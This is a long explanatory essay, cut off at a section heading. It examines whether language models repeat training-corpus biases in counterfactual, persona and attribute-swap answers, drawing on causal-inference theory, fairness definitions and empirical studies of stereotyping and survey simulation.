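# Whether language models reproduce the biases of their training data in counterfactual and what-if scenarios

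## What a counterfactual output is and when it counts as biased

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different, such as if a war had ended another way, a parliament had voted a law down, or a job applicant had been a woman instead of a man. Historians, economists and courts routinely make such claims, and people now put counterfactual questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A counterfactual output is the model's answer, which states what would have happened, or what someone would say or be, if the fact had been different. The changed fact is the question's premise.

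Bias is hard to recognise in answers to counterfactual questions because most of these questions have no right answer that anyone can look up. Suppose a model rewrites a man's biography as a woman's and turns the engineer into a nurse. The wording alone doesn't show whether the change reflects a real effect of sex on careers or repeats a stereotype, which is a belief that ties a trait to a group and that people apply to its members whatever they are actually like.

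### How a model arrives at an answer

In pre-training, the first of two stages in building a language model, the model processes a training corpus, a body of text that for current models includes much of the public web. At each point, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, to make the token that did come next more probable. This procedure does not separate facts from habits of writing. If "she" follows a certain phrase about nurses in nine texts out of ten, and nothing else in the context helps predict the next word, a probability of 0.9 for "she" gives the lowest error, regardless of what share of nurses are women.

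In post-training, developers turn a model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. This can change its answers in ways that have little to do with the corpus. Some Qwen models decline to infer a causal link even when a passage gives enough evidence for one, and Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) suggest in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that cautious post-training data may be the reason.

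The model then writes its answer one token at a time. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) describe how a neural network maps the text so far to a set of probabilities, a sampler draws one token at random according to them, and the process repeats with that token added. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Once the word "woman" appears in a biography, the probability of every later token depends on it.

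A setting called temperature controls how closely sampling follows the model's learned probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the sampler uses those probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. If a model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40% after some job title, the shares become about 69% and 31% at a temperature of 0.5, and about 88% and 12% at 0.2. Near zero, the model writes "he" practically every time. An output can therefore be more skewed than the corpus even if the model has learned the corpus's proportions perfectly.

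### Three kinds of request

A what-if question about events concerns the consequences of changing a premise, either in history or in a situation the user describes. One example is how the 1920s would have gone if Germany had won the First World War. A researcher can check whether the answer respects the premise and whether its reasoning is coherent, but cannot check the outcome, because there is no record of what would have happened.

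A persona prompt instructs the model to answer as a person with given traits, for instance as a retired farmer with a view on immigration. Because retired farmers exist, their survey answers can serve as a human baseline for scoring the simulated ones. Many persona prompts ask for a description of a group and involve no counterfactual. They become counterfactual when the question concerns a particular person who lacks the trait, such as what this city lawyer would think if she had spent her life on a farm.

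In an attribute swap, researchers change one stated trait in an input or a generated text and compare the results. A tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) describes Jamie, a fictional 28-year-old man who works as a software engineer. If "man" is changed to "woman", the model might keep Jamie as a software engineer or make Jamie a nurse. Because Jamie is not real, the model's two outputs are compared with each other rather than with an actual career.

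### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers use causal terms loosely when they write about language models. They return to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of question. Prediction rests on association, such as what income is likely if a record belongs to a woman. An intervention sets a value and looks at the result, such as what incomes would follow on average if someone changed the sex on a batch of records to "woman". A counterfactual concerns a case that has already turned out one way, such as what a man who earned 80,000 would have earned as a woman.

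The counterfactual needs more information than the other two because it has to carry over everything else that was true of this man, including things his record leaves out. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) summarises Pearl's three-step procedure for doing this. Abduction infers the unseen background factors from what is known about the case. Action changes the premise. Prediction works out the consequences while keeping the background factors the same. If income were an amount for sex plus a remainder for everything else, one would subtract the amount for men from the man's 80,000 to find his remainder, then add that remainder to the amount for women.

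How much else may change along with the premise is a matter of choice. The philosopher David Lewis held that counterfactuals are vague on this point and that different contexts settle it differently. People usually keep the past fixed and alter only what follows the change. On a "backtracking" reading, however, a different present requires a different past. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) gives the example of asking how many people would have ridden the Washington metro had Hillary Clinton taken office in January 2017, which requires first supposing a different election result. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that fairness tests require someone to decide which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world.

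Language models add a further complication, because changing a word and running the model again is only an intervention. Chatzi and colleagues imagine a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue, the sampler draws new random numbers, and the reply may now end by thanking the user and asking for their favourite colour. To find out what the model would have written the first time had it said "purple", we have to reuse the original random numbers. The reply might then say that purple is the colour of lavender.

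Both teams do this by writing the sampler as an explicit formula. For each candidate token, it adds a random number, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. Chatzi and colleagues keep the random numbers from the first run, while Ravfogel and colleagues infer them from the finished text. The formula is an assumption, since other samplers would match these token probabilities and still give different counterfactuals, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. The method can only recover what the model would have written, not what would have happened to anyone.

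### Three yardsticks for bias

People who call a counterfactual output biased may be making any of three comparisons.

One way to judge whether an output is biased is to compare it with the training corpus. The output is biased in this sense if it reproduces a skew in the text from which the model learned. Showing this requires counts from the corpus or a good substitute. This kind of bias concerns where an answer comes from, and the answer may still be true because a skew in the corpus can be accurate.

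Another comparison is with real people. The output is biased if it exaggerates, understates or invents a difference between groups. But the human baseline can itself be skewed. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that estimates crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where there are more police, so a model that matched those records exactly would reproduce patrol patterns along with any differences in crime.

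The remaining option is to compare the output with a rule that the answer should not change. If a loan recommendation changes when the applicant's race does, the output breaks a rule of equal treatment. This test needs no survey or corpus count, but it does require a judgement about which parts of an answer should stay the same. When the sex of a biography's subject changes, the pronouns should change too, but people disagree about whether the job title may change as well.

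Pay shows how these verdicts can differ. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026), American women in full-time jobs had median weekly earnings of $1,089 in 2025, 82.1% of the men's median of $1,326. The Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* gives a similar ratio for people who worked full-time all year: 80.9% in 2024, down from 82.7% in 2023. If a model generates a thousand salary records in which the women's median is 82% of the men's, its output agrees with the official statistics, and quite possibly with a corpus full of articles about the pay gap. If the same model then proposes salaries for two applicants who differ only in sex and offers the woman 82% of the man's figure, it breaks the rule of equal treatment. The official ratio doesn't justify the lower offer, because it compares all full-time women with all full-time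 men, across every occupation, and these two applicants want the same job.

Conversely, equal medians for men and women can hide an effect of sex on individual records, as Chatzi and colleagues found in fictional census records generated by a small Meta model.

Accuracy does not guarantee fairness either. Ricardo Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a business owner who is more likely to default on a loan because customers are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. A lender who predicts this correctly and refuses the loan makes the owner bear the consequences of the customers' prejudice. Silva suggests that banks and governments could share the cost of failure, a policy remedy that no prediction can provide. Similarly, a truthful what-if answer about what would have happened to a person in an unfair world may be the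 wrong basis for deciding how to treat that person.

### Direct and total effect

An attribute swap can measure two different quantities, depending on what the tester lets the model rewrite. The following record is invented.

| Version of the record | Education | Job | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, man | Master's degree | Engineering manager | 80,000 |
| Woman, all else fixed | Master's degree | Engineering manager | 76,000 |
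| Woman, education and job regenerated | Bachelor's degree | Office manager | 65,000 |

The direct effect, the change in income when only the trait is altered, is minus 4,000. The total effect, the change when everything downstream of the trait may alter too, is minus 15,000. The remaining 11,000 can be attributed to education and job only if the effects add together. If being a woman lowered the model's income figure more in management than in office work, the total could not be split this way. A single pair of records could also differ by chance, so a real test repeats the comparison over many records.

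A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it assigned men and women the same income within every job but kept giving women the worse-paid jobs, the direct effect would be zero and the total effect large. The order of fields in a record also matters, because a model generates text from left to right and a field can only influence what comes after it. In the records that Chatzi and colleagues generated, education came after income, so changing education could not affect income.

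### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned the rule of equal treatment into a formal definition. Write A for the protected trait, X for the other things known about a person, and Ŷ for the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′ of the trait,

P( Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a ).

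Both sides concern the same person, with actual trait a and actual record x. The left side keeps the trait at a, while the right side changes it to a′, along with everything the trait causes, and leaves the person's background factors the same. The basic criterion therefore tests the trait's total effect on the outcome, as Silva confirms, though later variants exempt some of the ways a trait can influence it.

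Their car insurance example shows why they did not rely on the direct effect alone. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of a certain race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges extra for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race, even though its formula doesn't include race. If we change the race in a customer's file but keep the red car, the price stays the same, so the direct effect is zero. The unfairness shows up as a change in price when the choice of car is allowed to change with race.

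Meeting the criterion can make predictions less accurate. Using a survey of 21,790 American law students, Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from test scores, earlier grades, race and sex, with a typical error of 0.873. Their two counterfactually fair versions had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. These versions were fair only if the researchers' diagram of what causes what was right, and no experiment can fully confirm such a diagram.

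### Can race or sex change while all else stays the same?

Legal reasoning often assumes that a person's race could be different while everything else stayed the same. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that Pearl supported his causal account of discrimination with an American ruling in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

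Kohler-Hausmann argues that this question has no clear meaning. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and finds that shops give him newspapers for free and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. The example sets aside the practical problem that nobody can change a person's race at will, because her objection is about what race is. Most social scientists profess the view that race is a position in a system of housing, schooling, law and social expectation, and that visible signs only mark this position. On this view, race has shaped a person's life since before birth, so changing it at the age of 23 and keeping everything else the same produces a biography that hardly anyone could have had. The swap looks like an ordinary counterfactual but is a backtracking one, since it would require a different past.

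To avoid this problem, statisticians had already proposed studying the person who makes the decision and varying only the race that this person perceives. Kohler-Hausmann replies that the same problem arises in how the decision-maker interprets the application. If two applicants list the same high-school diploma, an employer may read it differently depending on the applicant's race, because American schools remain segregated and unequal. The two applications then differ in more than race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) have since examined the wider practice of defining the effect of race as the effect of perceived race.

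"Counterfactual Fairness" appeared two years before Kohler-Hausmann's paper and replied to an earlier form of the objection. Kusner and colleagues treat "race" as shorthand for a bundle of more specific events, each of which someone could change separately even if nobody could change them all together. An experiment that randomises the names on job applications changes one of them, the perception of race. This is a good answer to the complaint that race is impossible to manipulate, but it doesn't address the diploma example, where one part of the bundle alters the meaning of the others. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, calls the argument from race's many components an old "zombie" and declines to discuss it.

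*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) compares race to the colour red. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, one can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red, and both statements are true at different levels of detail. "Red" is a legitimate cause because every shade of red has the same effect on the bird. Mossé and colleagues propose that race stands to names, schools, ancestry and neighbourhoods roughly as red stands to its shades. Nobody can change race without changing some of these details, which is no more mysterious than being unable to make a thing red without giving it a shade. The analogy holds only if different ways of changing the details have about the same effect on the outcome. In a well-known American experiment, applications with white-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks than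 applications with Black-sounding ones. For Mossé and colleagues, that figure measures the effect of race only if changing the name alone has the same effect as a fuller change of race would. They leave this open to challenge on empirical and moral grounds.

The total effect of sex is easier to estimate than that of race. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) relays the point that biological sex is in effect assigned at random at birth, so that simply comparing men and women can estimate its total effect on later life. Race is not random in this way because it is tied to ancestry and family circumstances, and social gender is not random either.

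Anyone can replace "man" with "woman" in a language model's input and leave the rest unchanged, because a text, unlike a person, has no upbringing that would also have to change. The dispute is over what the resulting number measures. On Kohler-Hausmann's view, the loss of 4,000 in the invented record is the model's response to the word "woman" next to a particular degree and job. It can still be evidence of discrimination, as she accepts that résumé experiments are, but only because of a moral conviction that people with these credentials deserve the same pay. A gap of zero would not rule out discrimination, because the degree may already reflect unequal schooling.

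A follower of Kusner and colleagues would look at the 15,000 first, at least where the output feeds into a decision about someone. That reader should also ask where the new education and job came from, because counterfactual fairness requires an explicit, defensible causal model, whereas a language model regenerates the record from whatever associations between sex, schooling and work it has picked up. Based on the condition that Mossé and colleagues set, a tester can also run a quick check by signaling sex in several ways, such as a first name, a pronoun or a women's college, and seeing whether income moves by a similar amount each time. If income falls by 4,000 with the pronoun but doesn't change with the name, the test has measured the effect of the pronoun rather than the effect of sex.

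## The case that what-if answers restate the training text

One view is that a language model answers a what-if question by restating its training text. Training teaches a model which words tend to go together. The training text records what happened and what people have said about each other, but it has no record of outcomes that never occurred. On this view, a model asked about such an outcome has to answer with whatever usually accompanies the words in the question. If the question puts a woman in a man's place, the answer includes what people usually write about women.

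### Learning which words go together

Few people dispute that pre-training makes a model mirror its corpus. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a model can do well at its training task and still do harm, because predicting unjust text accurately means reproducing the injustice. They expected the text to be skewed because much of it comes from unequal societies and some communities write far more of it than others. They cite a test in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Other stereotypes only show up over many answers, for example if a model wrote a thousand stories and none had a female villain.

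A program can learn a stereotype without anyone stating it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) reviews studies of programs simpler than language models, which represent each word by the words that appear near it. After training on ordinary text, these programs show associations much like those that psychologists find in people.

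The weak point in the argument is the phrase "which words go together". It can mean narrowly that words like "nurse" and "she" often appear near each other, or broadly that there are regularities of any kind that help to predict the next token, including the rules of arithmetic. The argument is valid only with the narrow meaning, but the facts about training establish only the broad one.

### Outcomes that nobody could record

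Every event has only one outcome. Archives record what happened in Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, but not what would have happened after a milder one. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and collecting more records does not solve it.

Experiments don't fully solve the problem either. *RAudit* (2026) summarises the causal hierarchy theorem: without added assumptions, data on associations are not enough to answer questions about interventions, and data on interventions are not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 unemployed people to a training course and another 100 to no course, and half of each group finds work. This could happen if the course affected no one, or if it helped some people find work and kept equally many others from finding it.

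| | The course affects nobody | The course helps half and harms half |
|---|---|---|
| Found work with the course | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Found work without it | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Would a participant who found work have found it anyway? | Always | Never |

A corpus could include a flawless report of this trial and still not settle what would have happened to any one participant.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies this kind of argument to current models. It holds that a system that models only associations cannot reliably answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals, and that step-by-step reasoning doesn't help because the system only predicts more tokens and never works through a model of causes.

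But the theorem also applies to people. No historian has observed Germany after a milder treaty, and historians who write about it rely on assumptions about how economies and governments work. The theorem shows that a good what-if answer needs such assumptions, but not whether a language model can get them from text.

### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that models copy causal assumptions from text. Its main example is altitude and temperature. A scientist can discover that higher places are colder by comparing measurements from many towns, but anyone can also read it on Wikipedia. For a language model, the sentence stating this fact is data like any other, and it tends to occur near questions about mountains and cold. The paper calls this a "loop hole" in the theorem because the text contains the assumptions that the measurements lack.

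Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. In a toy model of this correlation, a coin flip decides whether a country is rich. For rich countries, a second flip decides whether they love chocolate and a third whether they have many laureates, while poor countries get neither. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of the chocolate-loving ones. Making a country picked at random eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter. National statistics on chocolate and prizes alone can't show whether a quarter or a half is the right answer to the what-if question, but a sentence saying that wealth explains both can.

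"Causal Parrots" conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it best reduced the training error. Such a model can still be right. If someone asks how warm La Paz would be at sea level, it can correctly answer "warmer" by repeating a fact it was trained on. The conjecture predicts errors where the training text is wrong or doesn't cover the question.

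Zečević and colleagues' own tests support their conjecture only weakly. Proving it would require finding the facts in the training corpus and showing that repeating them minimises training error, and they concede that both are nearly infeasible. They tested only whether models give known causal facts as answers. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 got 61% right and Meta's OPT 19%, so these models were poor at repeating known facts. GPT-4 got about 90%. It also answered all 20 questions about causal chains correctly, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. No encyclopedia covers whether B causes E in a made-up chain, so this looks more like applying a rule than repeating a fact. The researchers suspect that their questions were in GPT-4's training data, but they can't check without the corpus, so it is hard to see how any correct answer could refute the conjecture.

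A better test removes the familiar words. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) took yes-or-no questions that supply the causal relations and probabilities needed for the answer, and replaced words like "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2. The calculation stays the same, so a model that performs it should score just as well. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, when guessing would get about 50%. The drop was 21 points for questions about vaccines, and close to zero for questions that had used made-up words from the start. Nine larger models, several from 2025 and 2026, lost 6.7 points on average.

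These results fit the parrot argument well for interventions, but less well for counterfactuals, where the small models' accuracy fell only from 56.0% to 53.4%. Yu and Zhou attribute this to the form of the questions. A simpler explanation is that the models barely beat chance to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The models also had to answer without working anything out first. Yu and Zhou found much larger drops, 27 points for the small models, on everyday what-if questions with four possible answers. But those questions don't give probabilities, and replacing their nouns removes information that a person would need too.

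*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on causal questions built from news published in 2024, after the models' training data ended. All four did worse than on older question sets, and Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, stayed below 70% on the harder version of the test. Chi and colleagues conclude that models retrieve causal knowledge and cannot derive it. However, the harder version included deliberately misleading causes, which would make it difficult even with familiar news, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the drop.

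### What outsiders write about a group

The parrot argument concerns facts about causes, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make a related argument about people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They studied persona prompts, which researchers and companies use to replace survey participants. Writers rarely mention their own race or disability, so when a text contains the words "a blind person", the author is often someone else. A model prompted to answer as a blind person therefore draws on what sighted people write about blindness as well as what blind people write.

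To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 participants across 16 identities in the United States. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions in each persona, 100 times per question. They then used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

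On questions about what life is like for a member of the group, the answers for a White person were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models), compared with 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On political questions, the counts were 32 of 48 for a non-binary person, 27 for a person with impaired vision and only 15 for a White person. One GPT-4 answer on immigration, written as someone with impaired vision, dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

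Wang and colleagues suspect that misportrayal is worst for the groups that outsiders write about most, although they did not count texts to check. Their indirect evidence is that replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black men. This would be expected if models associate the label with text about the group and the name with text by its members.

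They also found flattening, in the sense of too little variety within a group. Over 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible ratings. Wang and colleagues blame the training objective for rewarding the likeliest text, but this explanation doesn't work as stated. As with "she" and nurses, the error is lowest when a model's probabilities match the shares in the text. Suppose 70% of the texts by a group's members favour a policy and 30% oppose it. If the model gives "favour" a probability of q, its average training error is

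−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This loss is 0.61 when the model matches the text's share, q = 0.7, and 1.39 at q = 0.99, so the training objective penalises a model for dropping the minority view. Low temperature isn't the cause either, since the researchers sampled at temperature 1. Post-training is a likelier cause, and the researchers suggest it for the two GPT models. One of the other models had learned from chats without moralising answers and was still too uniform, but it had also been post-trained as a chatbot.

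The same problem can arise with what-if questions about a person. When a user asks what a sighted lawyer would think about immigration if she had been born blind, the model has the same outsiders' writing to draw on.

### Stereotypes in models that pass bias tests

Developers train their assistants not to voice prejudices found in the corpus, but Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that this training can leave a good deal of bias in place. They first confirmed that GPT-4 does well on explicit tests of bias. On ambiguous questions, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job, it correctly replied 98% of the time that it lacked the information to answer.

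They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with words. In their version, the model gets a shuffled list of words and must write one of two names or group labels after each. The score is the share of one group's words that fit its stereotype, plus the same share for the other group, minus 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned five arts subjects and two sciences to "girl", and five sciences and two arts subjects to "boy", which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1.

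In a second test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then decides which role to give each. After describing a married couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary job and a White candidate for an executive job. Across 33,600 different prompts and eight models from 2023 and 2024, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared in the word pairings and 19 in the decisions, though the decisions were less skewed. In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the word score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a stereotyped decision.

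This matters for what-if requests because they are seldom openly about bias. If someone asks how a town would have fared had its mine stayed open, the model has to write a story and choose who manages the mine, who drinks and who leaves for university. These choices are more like assigning Julia and Ben to workshops than like saying whether women make bad managers, so a good score on explicit tests is weak evidence of how a model will make them. Attribute swaps have a further problem because they compare an actual man with an imagined woman, and Bai and colleagues found more bias when GPT-4 compared two people than when it considered one. When asked about female students alone, GPT-4 endorsed science 91% of the time and humanities 100%.

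Extending these results to what-if answers is still an inference, because Bai and colleagues did not ask what-if questions. The word test also allows only the pairings as output, and *Could you be wrong* (2025) cites this as part of the reason for calling the bias implicit. A longer answer leaves room to correct a biased first response. When Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models, turning on step-by-step reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1, although these are different models. The scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

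Apsel and Jones found that reasoning brought no comparable reduction in the associations of neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". This may be because reasoning helps a model avoid the stereotypes that its developers targeted in post-training. If so, a carefully reasoned what-if answer could be free of well-known prejudices and still follow habits of wording that nobody thought to correct.

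These tests also do not show that the stereotypes come from the corpus. Bai and colleagues do not explain how the bias arises, and suggest that post-training, in which people choose between pairs of answers, may have strengthened the bias in comparisons. Identifying the source of a bias requires evidence from the training data.

### What else the corpus contains

The claim that the corpus only records what happened is too strong. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) answer the parrot argument by arguing that a corpus is full of experiments. Scientific papers describe what researchers changed and what followed, and programmers write up how they tracked down a bug. The results are still experimental evidence when someone reads about them instead of running the experiment. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026)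 adds that causal statements in scientific text reflect real causes because the people who write them understand those causes.

Lampinen and colleagues also showed that a program can learn a method from such material. They trained an agent to imitate an expert who changed each of five variables in turn, watched the effects, and then used the results to maximise a target. In the test, the agent discovered that variable D influenced variable E, which it had never done in training, and came close to the best possible result. The 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla did something similar in a text puzzle, but only when the examples in its prompt included explanations or reasoning. In both cases, the system could experiment during the test, which it could not do with a question about 1919.

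The corpus also contains people's answers to what-if questions. Judges explain whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's negligence, and economists estimate what unemployment would have been without a stimulus. Alternate history adds many more, including Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle*, Robert Harris's *Fatherland*, collections of essays by historians and years of discussion on internet forums. For popular subjects such as a German victory in the Second World War, a model can draw on many of these answers as well as on records of what happened.

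This corrects the argument but doesn't refute it. Alternate histories are imagined, and novelists choose outcomes that make good stories. A model that repeats them is still restating its training text, and a scenario's popularity is not evidence of its accuracy. Experiments provide better material, but mostly about what usually happens. As the invented trial shows, even a perfect experiment may not reveal what would have happened to one participant.

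It no longer follows that a what-if answer must come from familiar associations, but Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend a claim close to that. They say that most models, when asked a question such as "What if surveillance were community-led?", paraphrase their earlier stance instead of revising it, and they attribute such failures to next-token prediction. They cite other studies for this and report no experiment of their own. Direct tests can measure whether answers follow a changed premise.

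The claim is strongest for details that a model has no reason to settle one way or the other. Experiments and explanations in the corpus can supply reasons for an answer, but most what-if questions leave many such details open. A model asked how a family's life would have gone if the daughter had been a son has to choose a school, a job and a temperament for him, with little to go on except the word "son". It may restate the training text in these choices even if the same answer contains a sound causal argument elsewhere.

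## The case that models can answer beyond what the text repeats

Researchers who take the opposing view agree that language models learn associations from text, but they doubt that this limits a model to the most common association. Many different kinds of people wrote the corpus, and a prompt may select one group's pattern of opinion from it. A prompt can also supply facts about a person that make guesses from group membership unnecessary. A model may be able to learn reasoning from a changed premise as a procedure, much as it learns long division. Some of the group differences in a model's answers also reflect real differences between the groups.

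### Many groups in one corpus

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in real groups. They argued that GPT-3 had many biases, rather than the single one people tend to speak of, and that the background described in the prompt determined which one appeared.

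They also proposed a way to correct for some groups writing more of the web than others. Suppose city dwellers wrote 80% of a corpus and 70% of them support a policy, while rural people wrote the rest and 30% of them support it. A model prompted without a background would put support at 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If half the population is rural, the true figure is 50%, and a researcher can recover it by prompting with equal numbers of city and rural backgrounds. The correction works only if the model reproduces each group's answers correctly.

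Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for judging a model's answers, none with a numerical pass mark. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. They should also be able to infer from an answer the background given in the prompt. The answer should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. Across many answers, the relationships between ideas, traits and behaviour should match those in human data.

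In the first of three tests, GPT-3 received the backgrounds of real survey participants and listed four words to describe each American party. Human judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's political side correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing. In the second test, GPT-3 completed a sentence about how a person had voted for president. It matched the participants' reported votes 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, although its training text ended in 2019. In the third, GPT-3 received eleven of a participant's survey answers and predicted a twelfth. Pairs of answers were about as strongly associated as in the human data.

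The voting test is easier than it looks because the background included the person's party. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, but assuming that they voted with their party would probably do about as well. For independents who leaned to neither party, agreement was 59%, 62% and 53% in the three elections, not far above chance.

The word lists raise a different problem because they test whether GPT-3 reproduces the stereotypes partisans hold about each other. In one list, generated for a strong Democrat, GPT-3 described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. A model can therefore have high fidelity and still restate its training text. The result shows that GPT-3 has more than one set of associations to restate. Argyle and colleagues also limit their claim to groups and do not expect a model to simulate a particular person.

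If a model's fidelity to real groups comes from the corpus, it should be visible before post-training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three models before and after post-training, using 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. The study prompted each model to answer as a member of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants, and measured how far apart the groups' answers were. Before post-training, these distances correlated with the real ones at 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 afterwards. This supports the idea that the corpus holds real information about groups. However, the models without post-training beat a guess that gives each option the same share in only 11 of 21 comparisons when every misplaced answer counted equally, and in 20 when near misses counted for less.

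Models also have trouble with prompts that name several traits. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found in Pew data that the opinions of a group such as Black Republicans differ from the national average by roughly the sum of the differences for Black people and for Republicans. A model that used both traits should therefore make a mixture of the errors it makes for each trait alone. Across eight models, the error for one trait alone matched the model's actual error better than the mixture did in 75–82% of cases. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78%, compared with about 40% expected from a model that combined the traits perfectly and about 84% from one that always dropped a trait. Instructing models to combine both traits didn't help.

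The models dropped race and religion more often than the real data warranted, although these are the strongest influences on opinion in the surveys. In the two model families where the researchers could check, the models already did this before post-training. The researchers tested at most three traits at a time, whereas Argyle and colleagues used about ten, so a fuller background might work better. But the finding weakens the idea that a list of traits is enough to elicit the matching group's opinions.

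### Predicting answers that did not exist yet

Results from the 2012 and 2016 election surveys were public before the cutoff for GPT-3's training text, so the model could have matched them partly by recall. Most tests that use published surveys have the same problem. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, avoided it by registering a model's predictions before anyone had answered the questions.

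One study used a yearly survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the background and 258 answers of each of 1,271 people who took part in 2025, then had it predict each person's answers to 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. They registered the predictions in July 2026, and 1,161 residents answered the questions afterwards. When the questions were ranked by average answer, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.88 for differences between city and county residents, 0.68 for differences between Black and White residents, and 0.08 for differences between conservatives and liberals, who hardly differed on these local matters.

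Ten of the questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but leaving them out raised the correlation for average answers to 0.80. Recall of the answers therefore can't explain the result, though associations still might. GPT-4.1 predicted that city residents would be less satisfied with local businesses, and a model can make that prediction by drawing on what people generally write about cities.

The errors are consistent with that. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the racial difference, ignoring its direction, the correlation fell to −0.05. Text often indicates which of two groups worries more about something, but seldom by how much. The model also did poorly on local details. It predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about the neighbourhood of Homeland, but 56% said they knew nothing.

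### Interviews in place of group labels

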